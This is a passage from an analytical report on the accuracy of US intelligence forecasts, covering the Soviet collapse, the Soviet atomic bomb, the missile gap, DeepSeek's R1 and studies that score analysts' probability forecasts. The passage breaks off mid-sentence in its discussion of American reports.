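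Douglas MacEachin, who wrote the monograph on the CIA's record, ran its Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989. In late 1988 he told Congress that the agency had "never really looked" at the Soviet Union as a political system in which pressure for transformation might be building. Fischer, in *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, quotes him as adding that the CIA could not have published such a study anyway, because people "would have been calling for my head". His criticism was a little harsh, since his office had produced a long study of domestic stresses in 1986. But his analysts had expected no fundamental challenge to the regime in that decade, and his remark suggests they also had to consider how readers would react.

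The CIA's view changed in the spring of 1989. *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989) described the country as less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges and warned that nationalist movements could "tear the system apart" if unchecked. In September, Grey Hodnett, a senior analyst in the Soviet office, argued that the unrest would not pass. He expected the most serious crackdown to come in response to ethnic unrest, probably in the Baltic republics, where Soviet forces killed demonstrators in January 1991. But he underestimated the scale of the trouble, which he expected to remain mostly regional.

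Two months later, in the estimate of November 1989, the other agencies were more hopeful. They judged that Gorbachev could most likely manage the turmoil for two years without repression so severe that it ended his reforms. John Helgerson, the head of the CIA's analysis, dissented in the text, where he saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events" in that period. Berkowitz mistakenly attributes a sentence about a possible coup to a 1989 national estimate, when it comes from Hodnett's paper. This makes the agencies' agreed view look more farsighted than it was.

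By November 1990 the other agencies had come to share much of the CIA's pessimism. They set out four scenarios for the coming year and gave three of them a chance of "1 in 5 or less": anarchy, military intervention, and real progress towards a new system. That left at least a 40 per cent chance of the fourth, in which things would get worse without falling apart. They thought a coup was the least likely form of military intervention. Their anarchy scenario included the union's disintegration, along with mass migration and possible civil wars. Thirteen months later the union did disintegrate, but mostly by agreement among the republics' leaders.

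### The coup and the dissolution

The CIA did best at foreseeing the threat to Gorbachev. "The Soviet Cauldron", a memorandum of 25 April 1991 by George Kolt, head of its Soviet office, warned that leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB were preparing for a broad use of force in politics. It added that a return to dictatorship had poor long-term prospects and might fail even in the short term.

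Gompert and Hewett (1991), who worked on the National Security Council staff, also asked the CIA for a closely held analysis of how Gorbachev might fall and who might replace him. In its reply, *The Gorbachev Succession*, the CIA judged that his era was "effectively over". Its analysts thought hardliners were most likely to try to seize power if they feared that Gorbachev was about to share power with the republics. The analysts named the KGB's chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, as critical to any such move, and expected the defence minister, the interior minister and the vice-president to go along. Four months later these four men led the coup, launching it just before Gorbachev was due to sign the power-sharing treaty.

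In the President's Daily Brief of 17 August, CIA analysts warned that hardliners might act within days, but they could not give a date. The plotters moved the next day. President George H. W. Bush later recalled that he had received no specific information about what might happen or when, while Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, considered the same report a serious warning. Both descriptions are fair. The date was a secret that a source among the plotters could have revealed, but even Gorbachev had no such source.

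The record on the dissolution of the state is much weaker. In May 1991 the CIA reused parts of the succession paper in "Gorbachev's Future", which called the existing political system "doomed" and predicted a major shift of power from Moscow to the republics within a year. It did not predict that the country would disappear. In July the agencies wrote in a national estimate that a revolution would probably reshape the country within five years, and that the two likeliest outcomes were fragmentation into many states and a looser, voluntary union. The country broke up less than six months later.

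The agencies made their worst forecast in September 1991, after the coup had failed. They wrote that the Soviet Union and its communist system were dead, but ranked disintegration as the least likely of three outcomes over the next year and a loose association of republics as the most likely. In their defence, they had defined disintegration to include quarrels over control of nuclear weapons, and the republics did form a loose Commonwealth of Independent States in December. But Fischer acknowledges that the drafters did not foresee fifteen new countries. He thinks they gave too much weight to economic problems and too little to nationalism, and overlooked Yeltsin's wish to remove Gorbachev from power by dissolving the union.

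### The dispute over the size of the Soviet economy

The CIA's most influential critic was Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had earlier defended Team B. In 1991 he introduced a bill to abolish the agency and move its work to the State Department. He mainly complained that the CIA had greatly overestimated the size and health of the Soviet economy. He also wrote the foreword to Nicholas Eberstadt's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), which made similar criticisms. A New York Times editorial that year accused the CIA of mistaking a wrecked economy for a powerful one.

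CIA economists estimated that Soviet output had risen from about a third of American output in 1950 to almost 60 per cent in 1975, a figure critics often quoted, and had since slipped. To compare two economies, economists must value the goods of both at the same prices, and the answer depends on whose prices they use. Soviet output looked much larger in dollars than in roubles. The CIA therefore calculated both ratios and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. With invented ratios of 75 per cent in dollars and 48 per cent in roubles, for example, the mean would be √(0.75 × 0.48), or 60 per cent. The real gap was also more than 25 percentage points, and a reader who saw only the mean would not know about it.

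A Soviet car or refrigerator was also usually worse than its American counterpart, and MacEachin accepts that the CIA almost certainly failed to allow fully for the difference. He says nobody has established how much this inflated the totals.

Other critics disputed the rate of growth, which the CIA put at slightly less than 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s. The economist Anders Åslund argued that Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense if this were accurate. Herbert Meyer, a former magazine editor brought into the CIA by its director, thought an economy with worsening shortages could not be growing nearly that fast. MacEachin replied that gross national product (GNP) counts everything a country produces, whether or not anyone wants it. Tanks, unsold shoes and half-finished factories could all add to growth while the shops were empty. This is a sound answer to Meyer, but it also means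 that GNP was a poor guide to the country's strength, though many readers used it as one.

The most embarrassing figure appeared in the CIA's *World Factbook 1987*, which put output per person $100 higher in East Germany than in West Germany. MacEachin explains that two teams had converted their figures into dollars by different methods, at a time when the exchange rate made West Germany look poor. Another CIA handbook published that year used one method for both countries and put West Germany 32 per cent ahead. MacEachin is probably right that the Factbook figure was a blunder and not the agency's considered view, although critics thought the true gap was much wider than 32 per cent.

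In 1991 a panel of outside economists reviewed the CIA's work for the House Intelligence Committee. They faulted its comparisons of the Soviet and American economies but described most of its reporting on Soviet growth up to 1988 as accurate and timely. They found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the CIA's annual public reports could think it had described a booming Soviet economy.

MacEachin asks whether the message would have changed if analysts had written "about 50 percent" or "two-fifths" instead of 60 percent. It probably would have changed in one respect, the burden of military spending. In 1988 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency put Soviet military spending at 15 to 17 per cent of national output. If the military estimate was right but the economy was a third smaller than estimated, a share of 16 per cent becomes 24 per cent. Overstating the economy could therefore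 have led analysts to understate the strain of the arms race, and that strain was one of Gorbachev's reasons for reform.

The CIA's supporters reply that its economic work restrained American fears of Soviet power. In Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, the retired CIA economist James Noren argues that without the agency's estimates of Soviet defence spending, American military budgets would have been much higher. His claim is hard to test, and he helped do the work he is defending.

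### The defence of the CIA's record

MacEachin has a larger stake in the argument than Noren. He directed the office whose work he was defending, later headed all the CIA's analysis, and published his monograph through the CIA. He also chose the excerpts. He replies to the charge of selectivity that about a third of the material had never been classified, so anybody could have checked it for years, and that the secret reports were consistent with the public ones, which the outside economists also noted. He includes some forecasts that went wrong, such as his office's expectation that Gorbachev would overhaul the party at a conference in mid-1988. Gorbachev did so that September, a few days after the office had warned that a confrontation in the leadership was coming.

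The documents are particularly damaging to Turner, a well-known critic. He wrote in 1991 that, as director, he never heard the CIA suggest that numerous Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. Yet at all four hearings on the Soviet economy where he testified between 1977 and 1980, CIA officials told Congress that Soviet leaders were aware of their economic difficulties. Turner also argued that it does not matter if individual analysts were prescient, because presidents receive the "corporate view", and this criticism holds up better. In November 1989 that view was too hopeful, although Helgerson's dissent gave readers the opposing view.

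Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated* (1995), argue that if anyone failed, it was the policymakers. They say the CIA warned repeatedly that a coup was a serious possibility, and predicted that the plotters would present themselves as a committee of national salvation. Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, but he and Richelson also interviewed officials who had received the reports. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, did not remember any warning precise enough to act on, and said that if there had been one it was "lost in the fog" of daily information. Gates remembered the warnings well, and said they had led the White House to set up a secret group under Condoleezza Rice to plan for a Soviet collapse.

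At least some officials, then, understood the danger and still supported Gorbachev. Berkowitz and Richelson explain that he was making concessions on German reunification and arms control that the Americans wanted to secure while he lasted. Officials also distrusted Yeltsin and feared that abandoning Gorbachev would help the hardliners. Given what the United States obtained from him, it is hard to call this a policy failure.

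### Why breaks are harder to forecast than trends

An analyst can check a forecast of slowing growth every year and correct it, but a collapse happens only once, and the years before it may look much like ordinary years. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year. It has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years but only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. An analyst could correctly tell a president that the regime would probably outlast his term but probably not survive the next ten years. To identify the exact year of the collapse, the analyst would need to know more than these odds.

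The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why that knowledge was so scarce before the East European revolutions of 1989. People who dislike a repressive government usually hide their dislike, because protest is dangerous. The danger falls as more people protest, so each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join.

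Kuran imagined a society of ten people. One has a threshold of zero and protests whatever the others do. Two will join once 20 per cent of the population is protesting, and the rest have thresholds of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The one protester makes up 10 per cent, which is not enough to bring in anybody else, and the government looks secure. If one of the two people with a threshold of 20 becomes slightly angrier, so that 10 per cent is enough, that person joins. That makes 20 per cent and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

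No outsider could have told the two societies apart beforehand, because nine people were silent in both and almost all of them had the same feelings. The participants could not have known either, since each knew only their own threshold. Kuran cited a survey of East Germans taken a few months after their revolution, in which 76 per cent said that it had taken them completely by surprise.

His argument reveals a weakness in the CIA's analysis from the early 1980s, which treated the Soviet people's passivity as a source of strength for the regime. Analysts would have seen the same passivity if many people were privately hostile and waiting for others to move. But because nobody can measure thresholds in advance, the theory can explain almost any revolution afterwards without helping anyone predict the next.

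It also fits the Soviet Union less well than Eastern Europe. By 1990 glasnost had made protest much safer, and people were no longer hiding what they thought. Kolt's memorandum cites a poll in which 52 per cent of respondents chose hypocrisy as the trait that best described Gorbachev. But nobody knew in 1991 what a few powerful people would do.

Much of MacEachin's defence rests on the argument that conditions made some change inevitable, but what happened depended on decisions that were not inevitable. Gorbachev might not have become leader. Shortly before the succession, American diplomats in Moscow thought Viktor Grishin, the city's party boss, had become the leading contender. Yeltsin could lead resistance to the coup because Gorbachev had allowed the election that put Yeltsin in office, and some military commanders might have chosen differently. Berkowitz adds that a harsher ruler could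 perhaps have kept the union going for a decade or more, while a more flexible one might have managed a smoother transition, as China's leaders did.

These arguments explain why nobody could have been certain, but not why analysts so rarely considered a break-up before 1989. An event that depends on a few decisions still has a probability, so in 1985 the agencies could have written that the regime had a small chance of falling and described what that chance depended on.

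### Whether outsiders did better

Most outside scholars did no better. According to Berkowitz, until the late 1970s most of them expected the Soviet Union to evolve, not collapse. Some specialists had long thought a multiethnic dictatorship with a planned economy was unstable, but hardly any would say when it might fall. Fischer writes that when the CIA turned pessimistic in 1989, critical assessments of Gorbachev were rare in the press and scholarly journals.

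A few outsiders anticipated a collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, though he expected a war with China to destroy it. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted its fall in 1976, partly because infant deaths were rising. Moynihan wrote in 1979 that it might break up along ethnic lines during the 1980s, which was closer to the truth than anything in the 1985 estimate. But hundreds of people wrote about the Soviet future, some were bound to be right, and in 1980 there was no obvious reason to believe these three over the others. Still, their forecasts show that a careful observer could consider a break-up without access to secrets.

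People inside the Soviet government were also surprised. Anatoly Dobrynin, a long-serving ambassador to Washington, believed that Gorbachev never foresaw how quickly Eastern Europe would leave the Soviet orbit. But Sergei Tarasenko, an aide to the foreign minister, later said that he and the minister realised in June 1989, after Poland's communists lost an election, that the Soviet Union itself would not survive. If he remembered correctly, they foresaw the collapse about two and a half years ahead.

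### Why the popular version overstates the failure

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, wrote in the foreword to Haines and Leggett's book that the intelligence he received was right more often than not. The documents support this on the economy and on the danger to Gorbachev. The belief that the CIA noticed nothing spread partly because the government kept most of the relevant papers secret until several years after the collapse. By then critics had made their case with the economic comparisons, which were public and easy to quote out of context. MacEachin found it most disturbing that former officials who should have read the reports also believed the CIA had noticed nothing, and he blamed poor communication between the agency and policymakers.

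The critics are right that no American agency forecast the dissolution of the Soviet state, even three months beforehand. They also have a good case against the economic comparisons. A less noticed failure came in the mid-1980s, when analysts knew how badly the economy was doing but did not seriously examine whether the regime could fall. Nobody could fairly have expected them to predict a date, but if they had worked through the possibility in 1985, the White House might have started planning for a Soviet collapse several years earlier.

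## Predicting when a new weapon or technology will arrive

The timing of the Soviet collapse was hard to predict because it depended on choices that a few people had yet to make. The arrival of a new weapon should be easier to predict, because physics and industry limit how quickly anyone can build one, and analysts can study both. Yet American agencies have expected some weapons years later than they arrived and others far too early. Of all the agencies' past work, these forecasts are the most similar to estimating when somebody will build AGI.

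The worst of these errors is being caught by a strategic technological surprise. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) defines this as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns the assumptions behind a government's plans, changes an important field and requires a major response. The surprise may be that the technology exists, when it arrives, how it is used or how fast it spreads. Policymakers must be the ones surprised, so a development can qualify even if specialists saw it coming. Maria Langan Riekhof was one of the two National Intelligence Council officials whom Gabbard dismissed in 2025.

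Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that policymakers partly decide what counts by how strongly they respond. The definition also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a government prepares for weapons that do not exist.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 6 July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, sent President Truman a one-page memorandum, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). He wrote that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a first Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the armed services agreed with him.

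The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest date US intelligence had forecast and nearly four years before the date it considered most probable.

Later accounts disagree on the size of the gap. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only "a few months" and that he did not think the agencies had been surprised, according to the historian William Burr (2009). The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written the same month, also compares the test only with the mid-1950 date. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, put the gap at one to four years, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Langan Riekhof and Lin write that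 the bomb came at least five years early and cite the 1948 memorandum, but its dates do not support that figure. Hillenkoetter's version is the most misleading, because he presented his worst case as his forecast, and the test came earlier than even the worst case.

The memorandum was one of a series. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces most of the others.

| Date of estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
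|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

As Steury observes, the estimates became more precise and less accurate. The way analysts arrived at the best figure in the table, January 1950, helps explain why. They judged that in June 1947 the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950.

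The American timetable turned out to fit the Soviet programme rather well. Historians now date the first Soviet reactor to 25 December 1946, 32 months before the test. Steury thinks the timetable was a poor guide because it made no allowance for what the Soviets could learn from spies, captured German scientists and published American reports, or for the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. But poorer ore and war damage seem to have roughly cancelled out these advantages. The analysts' larger mistake was to treat the American pace as the worst case and assume that the Soviets would probably be much slower.

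They assumed this mainly because of uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, and with Britain it controlled the main sources abroad. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help produce uranium. In a March 1948 report, analysts assumed that these controls were working and that shortages were holding the Soviet plants back.

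The agencies had good evidence against this view. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. No other use could account for so much calcium of that purity. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures, and shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of calcium leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

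This much calcium implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts reported in June 1947 that it seemed to point to two large reactors, but then discounted this evidence because they estimated that Soviet uranium reserves were too small for a project of that size. They had based that estimate on prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

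In the July 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter acknowledged that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The CIA raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could have by 1955. But it still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first bomb, even though scarce uranium had been a main reason for expecting it to come late.

Hillenkoetter did not mention spying. Steury found that the CIA's analysts believed until at least July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. By then Britain had convicted Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the Soviets details of the bomb from inside the project. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two to three years before mid-1953. Spying therefore explains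 between a quarter and a half of the error.

Better secret intelligence in 1949 did not improve the forecast of the first Soviet bomb. A State Department official's note on the July 1949 estimate describes definite proof that the Soviets were producing large amounts of heavy water. With either heavy water or very pure graphite, a reactor can turn natural uranium into plutonium, the explosive in the first Soviet bomb. The agencies had not heard "even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making or buying such graphite. They calculated that if the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the Soviets had in fact chosen graphite. The agencies had also found what looked like a finished plant for extracting plutonium, but the official thought the Soviets might have built it before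 they had anything to extract, "as we did during the war".

Published science might have helped at an earlier stage. Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later studied Soviet scientific journals that had lain almost undisturbed in the Library of Congress. According to Time magazine, they found that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any in the world by 1940. Two young Russians were the first to prove that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Ruggles and Kramish suggested, with the benefit of hindsight, that the Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the bomb took the Soviets so long. CIA analysts had hoped to track the postwar project through published papers, but Soviet discussion of the subject had stopped when the war began. Still, reading the journals could have corrected the widespread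 belief that the Soviets had started from nothing in 1945.

The agencies also gave the question little attention. The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them specifically on the Soviet bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in a paper they issued. By then other American officials had been examining the fallout for more than two weeks.

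The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test because the Air Force had prepared for a test that analysts did not expect soon. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered a system to detect foreign atomic activity. An interim version was working routinely by the spring of 1949, and on 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles from the test on its filters. If the government had set its schedule by the analysts' estimate of mid-1953, it might not have known about the bomb until the Soviets chose to reveal it.

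### The missile gap

Eight years later the agencies made the opposite error. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, in the summer of 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had cut their estimate for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200. Meanwhile, politicians argued about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961 the agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. According to a later estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviets deployed the first type of ICBM on four launchers.

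The February 1960 estimate, available as the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, explains how analysts arrived at 140 to 200 missiles. They knew a good deal about the missile from monitoring test flights, but they could not see how many the Soviets were deploying, so they estimated how many a Soviet planner would want. A force of 400 to 500 on launchers could severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, but building it by mid-1961 would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles for a substantial deterrent and for a pre-emptive attack.

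Analysts had wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they had tested as fast as was reasonable. According to the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 that their first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and had pressed ahead with a smaller one. The first missile was powerful and reliable, so its test record gave analysts little hint of the problem.

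Dissent did not help, because every agency shared the assumption. The lowest estimate for mid-1961, from Army and Navy intelligence, was about 140 missiles. The Air Force expected 185, rising to 640 two years later, and the State Department leaned towards 200. The CIA had also consulted some 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959.

As with the searches for Iraq's mobile factories, each failure to find Soviet missiles should have led the analysts to lower their estimate somewhat. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), based on a 1968 internal review, records their conclusion that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. That was reasonable in 1958, when they could observe very little of the Soviet Union. But in April 1960 a group of analysts from several agencies reported that the test range was the only operational ICBM site, and the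 estimate had hardly changed by the presidential election in November.

Policymakers' demand for a number made things worse. In early 1961 Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of national estimates, wrote in a briefing note that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred to give no figures. They gave them anyway because the missile was the one threat the United States could not counter. They had to infer how many there were until 1961, when better satellite photography let them count the launchers.

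The new pictures also roughly confirmed the agencies' estimate of about 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range launchers, aimed mostly at Europe. The Soviets had the industry to build many missiles, as the agencies believed, but had chosen to build more of the shorter-range type.

### Soviet biological weapons and India's nuclear tests

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. American agencies suspected a violation, and after an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States publicly asked whether a military laboratory had caused it. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The agencies learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989. He and a later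 defector described a network that employed tens of thousands of people and operated largely under Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

Two assumptions had made the programme easier to miss. One was that civilian institutes were doing civilian work. The other, common among Western experts, was that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The United States had reached that conclusion about itself in 1969, when it gave up its biological weapons.

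India's nuclear tests of May 1998 were a different sort of surprise, because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and its ability to do it again was not in doubt. The Hindu nationalist party that took office in March 1998 had also promised in its manifesto to make India a nuclear power. Yet American agencies gave no warning before the first explosions on 11 May. India had hidden its preparations from American satellites. It had learned what they could see when American diplomats confronted it with evidence of an earlier plan to test in 1995. Admiral David Jeremiah, who investigated the failure, said that both intelligence and policy officials had assumed the new government would behave as Americans would. They thought it would weigh the likely sanctions and hold back. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the tests as a strategic surprise because they altered the balance of power in the region.

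### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models then available. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and many in Washington assumed the restrictions would keep Chinese companies well behind.

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers. Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened, they write, but officials seldom talked to the researchers who followed it. The two also see a failure of imagination among outside observers, who had assumed that better hardware was always the answer. Chinese engineers compensated for weaker chips by tailoring their software closely to the hardware, a technique programmers had known for decades but which had fallen out of favour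 as chips became cheaper and faster.

Other accounts largely support the claim that people had overlooked public evidence. DeepSeek had published the model underlying R1 in late December 2024, with a technical report on the chips it had used and the cost of the final training run. The American stock market reacted only on 27 January, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day. Investors had strong reasons to read the report, so governments were not alone in neglecting it. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that month that the model's cost was about what one would expect from the steady fall in prices. His company sells a competing product, but his view fits Langan Riekhof and Lin's. But they do not show what researchers were predicting before R1, and experts often believe after an event that they had expected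 it.

The claim about export controls is harder to settle. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. The United States banned their sale to China only in October 2023, so DeepSeek's success was partly due to a gap in the controls. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that its main difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls did slow it down. A 2025 report by a House committee on competition with China, which Langan Riekhof and Lin cite, accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology and evading the controls. If the committee is right, clever software explains less of R1's performance than Langan Riekhof and Lin's account suggests. Whichever version is right, officials had placed too much confidence in the controls.

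### What the errors have in common

Analysts who lack evidence about a rival's programme tend to fill the gaps with their own country's experience. This can work, as it did when they estimated the time between the first Soviet reactor and the first Soviet nuclear test. It fails when the rival has different motives or methods. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, which relied partly on a uranium enrichment method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. In India's case, analysts assumed the government would weigh the consequences as their own would.

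Analysts are drawn to forecasts based on shortages because they can measure them. They could estimate tons of ore in 1947 and count advanced chips in 2024, but they had no good measure of how much effort a rival would put into getting round the shortage. Stalin's government was willing to process very poor ore on a huge scale, which a country with better ore would have had no reason to try. Analysts should still take bottlenecks into account. The awkward design of the first Soviet ICBM was a real one, and overlooking it led them to expect dozens of times too many missiles. Asking whether a rival faces a shortage is less useful than asking how much effort it would take to get round it, and whether the rival wants the weapon enough to make that effort.

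Agencies also tend to trust secrets over published material. This seems to have hurt them with India and DeepSeek, where a party manifesto and a technical report were open to anyone. The Soviet bomb fits this pattern less well, since analysts trusted published geology over an excellent secret source, possibly because many of them were scientists unused to reports from spies. Journals could not have revealed the number of Soviet missile launchers or the purpose of Biopreparat, which agencies needed satellites and defectors to discover. Published work is most useful for judging what a rival's scientists can do, and sometimes what its leaders intend, but a government can usually keep the scale of a programme out of print if it wants to.

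## How accurate intelligence forecasts are overall

September 11, Iraq, the Soviet collapse and the Soviet bomb are well-known cases because the agencies got them at least partly wrong. Failures lead to inquiries, declassified files and books, while a correct forecast that a government will survive the year attracts no attention. Agencies also often hide their best successes to protect sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics have generalised unfairly from a handful of cases. Nobody can check whether that criticism is unfair, because the US intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates.

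The bias may also run the other way, in the agencies' favour, because nobody investigates a wrong forecast that did no harm and agencies have a say in what to declassify. Both problems can be avoided by taking a whole set of forecasts, right and wrong, and comparing each with what happened. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not do this. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) found that many American officials resisted the idea and were more comfortable with critical reviews of the analysis. A reviewer can judge whether an analyst reasoned well, but can't tell from one report whether events the agency calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time.

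### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events occur. To be useful, their forecasts must also separate events that happen from events that don't, which researchers call discrimination. Suppose there will be a coup in one of ten countries this year. An analyst who gives every country a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told the president which country is most at risk. A better analyst would give the right country 80 per cent and the others 5 per cent each.

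The Brier score rewards both skills. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75 per cent scores (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, if the event happens, and 0.75², or about 0.56, if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. In the coup example, the analyst who said 10 per cent for every country averages 0.09, while the one who picked out the right country averages about 0.006. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help them.

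Some researchers add the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles the score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) does this, so the correct 75 per cent forecast would score 0.125 on its scale. All the Brier scores below use the scale from 0 to 1.

### The Canadian forecasts

The largest early study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to their forecasts in internal drafts, but the final reports left the numbers out. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts checked what had happened.

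In 94 per cent of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.240. The analysts were also underconfident, which is unusual. Making their forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75 per cent to 90, cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

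Mandel and Barnes left out 372 forecasts that analysts had worded too loosely to convert to a probability, with terms such as "could" or "might", and another 381 because the experts could not tell clearly whether the event had happened. Counting the loosely worded forecasts as 50 per cent raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so excluding them does not explain the good result. Easy questions might explain it, but a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found analysts as accurate on the key judgements at the front of reports as on the rest. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013, and again found analysts well calibrated and underconfident.

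These are the best published results for any intelligence agency, and they suggest that routine work is much better than the famous failures imply. They are weaker evidence about surprises. The forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, whereas national estimates often look ahead five or ten years. The average also gives every forecast equal weight, so an analyst could have entirely missed the Arab uprisings, which began during the study period in the region these analysts covered, and still had an excellent score.

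Good scores may also depend on how an agency produces its reports. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), about 2,000 national security officials judged how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. These were quick personal judgements, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend theirs to managers and colleagues, which Mandel and Barnes think made them more careful.

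### The American reports

American agencies have published much less. Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), studied 99 forecasts from 41 reports that analysts from several agencies wrote together between 2012 and 2014. The reports stated likelihoods in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts who had not written the reports to estimate the probabilities these words implied. One to four of them gave an estimate for each forecast.

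The researchers compared these figures with the intelligence community's own prediction market, which ran on a classified network. Participants traded shares in possible events, using points instead of money. If a share that pays 100 points when an event happens trades at 60, the price implies a 60 per cent chance of the event. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the market before its funding ran out in 2020.

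On average the reports' probabilities were 0.416 away from the outcome and the market's were 0.302 away. Neither was well calibrated:

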